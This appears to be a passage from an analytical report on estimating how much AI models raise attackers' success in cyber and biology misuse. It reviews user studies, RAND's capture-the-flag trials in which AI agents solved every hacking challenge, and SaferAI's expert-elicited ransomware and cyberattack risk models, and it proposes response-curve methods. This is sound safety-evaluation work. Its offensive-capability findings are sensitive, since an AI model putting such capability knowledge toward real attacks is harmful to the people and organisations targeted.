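Chang and colleagues tested whether a model's own score determines how much it helps its users, which would let analysts skip human studies. In addition to studying people who used GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, they ran each model alone and collected 50 answers per question. When the models could answer freely, GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than Llama-3.1-8B on average. The gap was 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot and 5 among those who answered on their own before using it.

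Assuming all these gaps are centred on a success rate of 70%, the models differ by about 1.2 logits and their users by 0.2 to 0.4. The difference between users is then only a fifth to a third as large as the difference between models. Two models are too few to show whether this fraction stays the same for stronger ones.

The AI models' scores on individual questions also predicted users' gains poorly, with a correlation of 0.26 or 0.27 depending on whether people answered alone first. Noise must partly explain why the correlation was so low, because the main study collected only about four assisted answers for each combination of question, model and condition. Chang and colleagues did check the effect of noise on a related figure, the correlation between the models' accuracy and their users' accuracy. It was about 0.45, but they would have expected 0.88 to 0.94, even with noise, if the two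 accuracies had really been the same.

The conversations suggest why the scores diverge. Users passed on the question almost unchanged, got an answer and submitted it in only 34% of them. Chang and colleagues also looked at conversations where users got a question wrong that GPT-4o always answered correctly alone, and found that GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of these. Users had often asked a related but different question, for instance by leaving out information needed to solve a mathematics problem.

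AI can also make people less accurate. With access to the chatbot, participants who had first answered on their own corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. If those two rates applied to everyone, anyone who was right more than 84% of the time alone would do worse with AI. A Rasch model with the same positive gain for everyone can't represent such losses.

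People can also gain from AI help on questions that the model fails alone. Riedl and Rosas report an effect of 0.80 on these questions (interval 0.59 to 1.01), which would raise a 30% chance of success to 49% if the effect is in logits. They argue that users can't have just copied the answers, since the model couldn't solve the questions. ChatBench casts doubt on this. On questions that a model almost always failed alone but its users got right, the model had supplied the right answer in nearly half of the conversations. The users' wording had apparently led the model to a solution that it missed in the benchmark run. A safety argument based on a model's failure at a proxy task therefore has to consider whether a user's prompts could help the model succeed.

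### Novices and security challenges

A person using a chatbot to hack has to understand its advice, carry it out, report what happened and ask again, whereas a person asking about a mathematics problem needs only one right answer. RAND, a policy research organisation, ran a study in which novices and technical users, some with a background in cybersecurity, attempted capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Participants could use leading AI models from August 2025 as chatbots. They almost never solved the harder challenges, even though they had eight hours for them, and RAND found no statistically significant uplift from the models.

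A statistically insignificant result doesn't show that uplift was zero, especially on tasks that hardly anyone solved. A gain of one logit would raise a 1% chance of success to 2.7%, and a trial would need about 1,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase.

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which RAND gave the same challenges to AI agents. The agents used Sonnet and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands and write software on the user's computer. They solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and intervened only when a process hung.

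The researchers conclude that anyone able to install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. That seems plausible, but they ran the agents themselves, so they didn't measure how often novices would succeed. In one case, an AI model also saved time because a different model had already made progress on the target. The challenges also had no active defenders.

The re-test changed both the AI model and the interface, so it can't separate their effects. Running the August 2025 models as agents and the newer models as chatbots would help. An agent's scaffold affects its fitted ability, and switching from a chatbot to an agent may matter more for a novice, because the agent takes over work that the novice couldn't do at all.

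When a person delegates a whole task to an agent, θ_with is close to the agent's own ability. A response curve fitted to AI results can then give the probability of success with AI, provided the benchmark conditions match the attacker's. If novices hardly ever succeed alone, that probability nearly equals the uplift. When the user has to do part of the work, the analyst needs a separate curve for people.

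### Novices in a physical laboratory

An agent on a computer can't take over physical work. In a trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, 153 novices worked in a biology laboratory, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some without. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks (consistent with 4 of 77 people), compared with 6.6% in the group without it (consistent with 5 of 76).

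With only nine completions, the trial provides little evidence about uplift. The estimated effect of AI is −0.25 logits, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 1.1. An effect at the upper end would raise a 6.6% chance of completion to about 17%. If AI had added one logit, a trial of this size would have detected the effect slightly less than half the time.

Results on individual tasks contain more information. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A ratio of 1.4 corresponds to a gain of 0.36 logits if the baseline is 5% and 0.85 if it is 50%. If the same ratio applied to each of three steps in a chain, the overall chance would rise 2.7-fold, but the interval would run from 0.4 to 18. That range includes both a lower chance of success and a much higher one, so the trial doesn't prove that AI gives novices no uplift.

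Better models may raise the chance of success less on physical steps than on digital ones. A physical step needs both the right advice and correct execution, so the weaker of the two limits success, as in Huang and colleagues' noncompensatory model of planning. If a novice has a 10% chance of carrying out the right advice correctly, better advice can't raise the chance of success above 10%. A model that also watches the work and corrects mistakes could improve execution. Results from the August 2025 chatbots and the mid-2025 laboratory models are therefore a weak basis for predicting how much later systems can help, though the laboratory result may stay accurate for longer than the hacking one.

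### An experiment to estimate an uplift curve

Each of these studies measured uplift for one or a few AI models. A risk analyst wants a curve that predicts it for a new model whose own ability is known from benchmarks. To estimate one, experimenters would need people of varied skill, AI models of varied ability, a shared set of tasks and random assignment. They could fit

P(success alone) = σ(θᵢ − bⱼ)

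P(success with model m) = σ(κᵢ + λαₘ − cⱼ).

Here θᵢ and κᵢ are person i's abilities without and with AI, and bⱼ and cⱼ are the difficulties of task j in the two conditions. The model's ability, αₘ, comes from running it alone on the same tasks. λ measures how much the user gains from an extra logit of model ability. It would be 0 if users gained nothing from a better model and 1 if they gained the full logit. The uplift is the probability of success with AI minus the probability without it, and the analyst can plot it against αₘ for a given person and task.

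Experimenters can calculate λ from two AI models, but checking whether it is constant would take perhaps six or eight, ranging from weak ones to the strongest available. They should offer some of the models both as chatbots and as agents, and calculate a separate λ for each interface. They should also measure people's skill beforehand on other tasks, so that chance successes in the main experiment don't affect the skill estimates. Tasks in risk domains would have to be safe substitutes for the real steps.

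The order of the conditions matters because people improve with practice. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 people logic puzzles in three phases. Two of the three groups could use help from a simulated AI in the middle phase. The 75 people who never used the help placed 90% more objects correctly per minute in the last phase than in the first. If everyone in an experiment worked alone first and with AI second, the measured uplift would include some improvement from practice.

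Reversing the order for everyone would create a different problem. Predictions based on performance in the middle phase were too high for people who had used the AI, which suggests that they had learned less than their assisted results implied. Assigning each person to a single condition would avoid carry-over, but the experimenter then couldn't compare the same person's θ and κ, and would have to rely on the skill measured beforehand. Another option is to randomise the order and keep one group without AI throughout, to measure how much people improve through practice alone.

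People also need time to learn what an AI system can do. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, asked people to estimate how an AI system or another person had scored on sets of 12 trivia questions. Those who received feedback made most of their adjustments over the first four to six sets. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) argues more broadly for studying how people learn to work with AI. An attacker may have months to practise, so a study with a single short session could underestimate θ_with.

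The number of participants a study needs depends heavily on how often people succeed without AI. If each person tries one task once, detecting a one-logit gain with 80% power takes about 65 people per group when half succeed without AI, 220 when 5% do, and 1,000 when 1% do. Giving each person several tasks reduces these numbers, but by less than if each person's results were independent of each other. Experimenters will therefore learn most from tasks of moderate difficulty, and will have to use the fitted curve to extrapolate to harder attack steps.

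Chang and colleagues paid the participants in their main study less than $5,000 in total, because each question was short. Eight-hour hacking sessions with 600 people would take 4,800 hours of participants' time. Simulated users would be cheaper. Chang and colleagues trained GPT-4o to imitate their participants, and on new questions, the success rates in its simulated conversations correlated with those of real users at 0.63 to 0.65. The average error was still 15 to 17 percentage points, about twice the uplift from a one-logit gain at a 5% baseline. Before this training, the simulator greatly overestimated success because it didn't make the mistakes people make.

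The most useful test would fit the curve to every AI model except the strongest, then predict how often people succeed with that one. The experimenters should publish these predictions before the trials with the strongest model begin, then check their calibration separately for novices and skilled users. If λ jumps once a model can do the whole task alone, a curve fitted to weaker models will understate the uplift. Without data from such an experiment, risk analysts mostly have to ask experts how much an AI system would help.

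## Expert estimates that turn benchmark results into risk

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, builds quantitative models of AI-assisted cyberattacks from expert estimates. It asks experts to suppose that an AI system can solve a given benchmark task and estimate how likely an attacker with that system is to complete a step of a real attack. An IRT curve also predicts success on one task from success on others, but the relationship comes from test results instead of expert judgement.

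### A pilot with one attack step

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried the method on a single step, in which a criminal group creates malware and deploys it inside a large company. Forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%. The researchers chose five exercises from Cybench and ranked them by first solve time, the time the fastest human team took. For each exercise, they asked experts to estimate the group's chance of success if that exercise was the hardest one its AI could solve.

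The researchers invited twenty experts. Seven answered every question in a two-hour online workshop, but two of them had misread the question, so the researchers removed their answers. The experts worked in two groups and had 15 minutes per exercise to make, discuss and revise an estimate. The averages below come from the published final answers of the five experts with estimates for every exercise.

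| Hardest exercise the AI can solve | First solve time | Group A (3 people) | Group B (2 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 27.5% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

For the hardest exercise, group A's estimate is 2.0 logits above the 25% baseline and group B's is 0.6 above it. If three independent steps each had these success probabilities, the two groups' overall probabilities would differ by a factor of nearly seven. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have little technical skill, so an AI that solves complex problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that the exercises isolate problems that real malware development mixes together, and that few people know how to use a language model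 well for such work. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more exercises of this kind won't resolve the difference, because the experts disagree about what the exercises measure.

The answers within each group were very similar, and group B's two members gave identical estimates for the last three exercises. The five answers are therefore closer to two independent opinions than to five. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because the exercises came in order of difficulty.

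Group A's average estimate nevertheless fell from Network Tools to Unbreakable. It should not have fallen, because an AI whose hardest exercise is Unbreakable can presumably solve Network Tools too. One expert, who lowered their estimate from 45% to 40%, said that Unbreakable was more tedious than creative and that the previous AI would be more useful for malware. The experts were judging how closely an exercise resembled the real step as well as how hard it was.

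### Nine scenarios, four factors

In December 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* extended the method to nine scenarios, from amateurs who redirect invoice payments to a state agency that steals weapons designs. Each model calculates expected annual damage as

attackers × attempts per attacker per year × P(success) × damage per successful attack.

AI can change all four factors, and modest changes compound. If each factor rises by 30%, the damage nearly triples.

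SaferAI began with a baseline for a world in which attackers get no real benefit from AI. It drew on incident reports, government figures and data from security companies, and an expert reviewed each model. Attackers rarely publish their failures, so success rates for individual steps are hard to find even for attacks without AI.

To estimate P(success), SaferAI broke each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 attacker tactics, such as initial access and lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others). The attack succeeds only if every included tactic does. Experts give one probability per tactic, even if the attacker uses that tactic several times. SaferAI decided against a full attack tree, the security counterpart of a fault tree, because data on particular networks are scarce and the tree would need too many expert estimates.

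Each estimate is conditional on the AI's benchmark level and on success at the previous tactic. Conditioning on the previous tactic alone can give the wrong probability for the whole attack, although SaferAI says it is enough because the attack needs every tactic to succeed. Suppose half of all companies run a faulty software version that makes tactics 1 and 3 succeed, both tactics fail at the other half, and tactic 2 succeeds half the time everywhere. The attack then works 25% of the time. But tactic 3 succeeds in half of the cases where tactic 2 does, so multiplying the three 50% estimates gives 12.5%. The error disappears if experts take "the previous tactic succeeded" to mean that all the earlier ones did too.

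SaferAI adds that the benchmark level helps explain why success at different steps is correlated. Ability helps explain this in the chain formula too, but neither can account for correlation caused by a weakness in the target that affects several steps.

### Human and simulated experts

SaferAI approached 43 security experts, and nine took part. They worked on one scenario, in which a gang of about ten experienced criminals with roughly $1 million holds a small or medium-sized company to ransom. For each of ten factors at each of five benchmark levels, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. Each expert made 50 sets of estimates this way, then repeated the exercise after a moderated discussion.

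For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security experts, because building all nine models with human experts would have taken far more of their time. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

A Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates. Software fits a probability distribution to each one, then repeatedly draws a value for every factor and multiplies the values. All the values in one draw come from the same expert, so an optimist's high estimates are multiplied together. With the pilot's answers for Frog WAF, for example, averaging the five experts' estimates and then multiplying across three independent steps gives 20%, while multiplying each expert's own estimates first and then averaging gives 24%.

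The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Only their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. SaferAI cautions that this may just be because a probability can't exceed 1. Some answers were odd. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, and another gave the same estimate at every benchmark level.

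In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the resulting increase in total risk could be less than a tenth of the increase implied by the human experts' estimates. Simulated experts supplied all the estimates in the other eight models, so those models may understate the risk.

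AI at the level of October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, ransomware against large companies and state espionage. The simulated experts had argued that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but SaferAI found that the shape of the experts' ranges was another cause. For quantities, the simulation uses a distribution with mean (a + 4m + b)/6, where m is the best guess and a and b are the limits. With a best guess of 10, the mean is about 24 if the limits are 5 and 100, but 10 if they are 5 and 15. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than those in the baseline, so the calculated damage could fall even when their best guess did not.

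SaferAI advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers at this stage. It considers the results useful for comparing and prioritising risks, and publishes the figures so that other experts can dispute specific ones. This limited use seems right, since eight of the nine models contain no human estimate of what AI adds.

### From a benchmark score to the hardest task solved

Before SaferAI can apply these estimates to an AI model, it has to turn the model's benchmark results into a single level, the hardest task that the model can solve. A fitted ability could help most with this conversion.

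BountyBench, a set of real software vulnerabilities, has no reliable difficulty ratings, so SaferAI had language models rank the benchmark's 47 tasks by difficulty and asked a security expert to check part of the ranking. An OpenAI agent running o3 had solved five tasks, at ranks 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. SaferAI then found the longest run of ranks, starting from 1, whose sum doesn't exceed 113. Ranks 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the agent got level 14.

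The estimates for level 14 assume an AI that can solve all of the 14 easiest tasks, but the agent solved only two of them. Under the same rule, a system that solved the five easiest tasks would get level 5. A Rasch model would assign the two systems equal ability because each solved five tasks. A person-fit statistic would also flag the agent's results as unusual, or perhaps the ranking as wrong.

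On Cybench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 99% of its attempts at exercises with a first solve time under 21 minutes, 50% at those between 21 and 90 minutes, and 14% at longer ones. These rates form a rough response curve, but SaferAI reduced them to a single hardest exercise, with a first solve time of 45 minutes. It then had to use the closest exercise below this for which it had expert estimates. The simulated experts had assessed one with a first solve time of 43 minutes, but the closest one the human experts had assessed had a first solve time of 11 minutes. The human experts' estimates for "current" AI therefore describe a much weaker system than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

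A fitted curve would make this rounding unnecessary. It would also keep the 14% success rate on the longest exercises, which is treated as zero when tasks are classified only as ones an AI can or can't solve. And it would resolve the pilot experts' question about whether "can solve" means once or consistently, and in one attempt or several.

SaferAI acknowledges that AI models don't all solve tasks in the same order, and suggests that future versions use latent factors to combine several benchmarks. An IRT ability is one such factor. But fitting an IRT model would need results from many more systems than the eight in Cybench's matrix, and BountyBench's leaderboard was already out of date when SaferAI used it.

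### What a fitted ability leaves to the experts

Measuring a model's ability perfectly would still not show whether a benchmark task resembles the real step. In SaferAI's discussions, experts thought that one BountyBench task about web servers might be more informative about initial access than harder but less relevant tasks. They found it especially difficult to get from hacking tasks to the last step, in which the gang persuades the victim to pay. Hacking benchmarks can't show whether progress in coding still brings equal progress in negotiation, however well a curve fits the results. Some experts doubted that it does, because developers now train models more heavily on technical problems.

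The experts also expected privilege escalation, in which an intruder gains administrator rights, to depend largely on how the company had set up its security. They warned that an AI working by trial and error could set off alarms. SaferAI's models include the defences companies have now but not the changes they might make in response to AI.

Experts also have to account for the attacker's own skill, because an ability fitted to AI results describes an AI working alone. Suppose a gang has a 25% chance of completing a step by itself and an AI agent has a 50% chance. If the gang can try the step both by itself and with the agent working alone, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 62.5%. That chance is 50% if the agent succeeds whenever the gang would have, and 75% if they never succeed in the same cases. None of these figures allows for the gang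 and the agent working together, which only studies with human participants can measure.

A response curve also has little bearing on the other three factors. The experts doubted that a lack of technical skill keeps people out of the ransomware business. The ransomware group LockBit, for example, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. More capable AI doesn't remove that barrier, though some experts thought newcomers might manage without a partner. SaferAI found that all four factors contribute about equally to the uncertainty in total risk, so knowing the success probabilities exactly would still leave most of that uncertainty.

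Curves would therefore improve the part of the model on which the nine experts already agreed most. The improvement would still have some value, because experts can agree and be wrong, and the pilot's two groups gave very different estimates of a probability. But an analyst who wants narrower estimates of total damage may learn more from data on the number of attackers.

### A Bayesian network for risk thresholds

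AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards, usually in words such as "meaningful uplift". In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) object that these thresholds are yes-or-no, vaguely worded and lack probabilities, and propose replacing them with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables connected by arrows. Each variable has a probability for each of its possible states, and these probabilities depend on the states of the variables with arrows pointing to it. New evidence about one variable changes the probabilities of the others.

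SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, but simple ones, in which the benchmark level determines the distribution of each factor. Jackson and colleagues want a richer structure, and their example of AI-assisted phishing has variables for how credible the messages are, who the attacker is, how many messages the defences catch and how quickly defenders adapt. This structure could represent the defenders' reactions that SaferAI leaves out, though each extra link between variables requires more conditional probabilities. SaferAI has numbers for its simple networks, whereas Jackson and colleagues mainly describe how to build and test a larger one.

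The network would draw on several sources, including benchmarks, red teaming (in which testers try to make a system do harm), incident data and expert opinion. An expert's estimate would count as some number of imaginary observations, depending on the expert's confidence. Suppose an expert puts a step's success rate at 30% with a weight of ten observations, which is equivalent to three successes in ten attempts. If testers then see 12 successes in 20 real attempts, the combined estimate is 15 out of 30, or 50%.

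A response curve could enter the network in the same way, with a weight that depends on its accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' test, the Rasch model's predictions were typically off by 21 to 25 percentage points. With errors that large, a prediction of 50% should count as much as only three to five observed attempts, and a prediction for an untried attack step should count even less. A few dozen real attempts at the step would therefore outweigh the curve almost completely.

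Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce and that no objective dataset exists for validating such a network. They suggest several partial checks, such as testing whether the network would have predicted known AI-assisted attack campaigns from earlier information. They also describe the probabilities as experts' plausible ranges rather than calibrated frequencies, which is a serious limitation for a fault tree.

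None of these works takes the probability of a basic event from a fitted IRT curve. SaferAI's pilot, its nine cyber models and the general procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* all use expert estimates. Jackson and colleagues list benchmarks among the inputs to their network but don't propose fitting response curves to them. These are only a handful of works, so other published risk models may use such a curve.

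### Expert placement with a fitted curve

The two approaches could be combined. Experts would judge how hard a real step is compared with benchmark tasks, and the item response curve would convert that judgement into a probability of success for any AI model with a fitted ability.

For each step, experts would see about a dozen benchmark tasks spread over the difficulty scale. They would pick the tasks that are about as hard for an AI system as the step, and give a range for the step's difficulty. Suppose they place it at 2 logits, with a 95% range from 0 to 4. If their uncertainty follows a normal distribution, its standard deviation is about 1 logit. The probability of success is then the average of σ(θ − b) over that distribution of b.

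| Ability of the AI model | Average chance of success | If the step is really at 0 | If it is really at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 50% | 2% |
| 1 | 30% | 73% | 5% |
| 2 | 50% | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 70% | 95% | 27% |
| 4 | 84% | 98% | 50% |

One placement covers every row, including models that nobody has released yet. SaferAI's ransomware scenario has six attack steps, and each expert had to make 30 sets of estimates, one for each step at each benchmark level. With this hybrid, six placements would be enough, and experts could spend the time they saved debating each one. The estimates would also never fall as the AI improves, whereas some did in the pilot and among SaferAI's simulated experts.

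The last two columns show why the calculation has to keep the range. If the experts have misjudged the step, the probabilities for all the models are wrong in the same direction. A simulation should draw one difficulty for the step and use it for every AI model being compared. It should also take the placements of all the steps from one expert at a time, as SaferAI does.

The poor difficulty labels in GPQA-Diamond are a reason to doubt that experts can place steps accurately. Researchers could check this with a small test in which experts place benchmark tasks without knowing their fitted difficulty. If the experts are well calibrated, about 80% of the fitted values should fall inside their 80% ranges. With 40 tasks, the standard error of that share would be about 6 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal severe overconfidence. If the ranges are too narrow, researchers can widen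 them before using them in a risk model.

Even if experts place benchmark tasks accurately, real attack steps may not belong on the same scale. To test this, evaluators would need safe copies of attack steps, such as the individual stages of AISI's simulated networks. Experts would place each stage on the scale in advance, and evaluators would compare the predicted success rates with the actual rates of AI agents that start at that stage. The test should include stages with active defenders, where concept drift is most likely. Evaluators should also keep the placements fixed and repeat the test with the next generation of models, because a risk model has to work for systems stronger than any used to fit the scale.

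The experts should also estimate the success rates of the same stages without the curve. If these estimates have a Brier score as good as the hybrid's, the curve only saves the experts time and doesn't make the probabilities more accurate.
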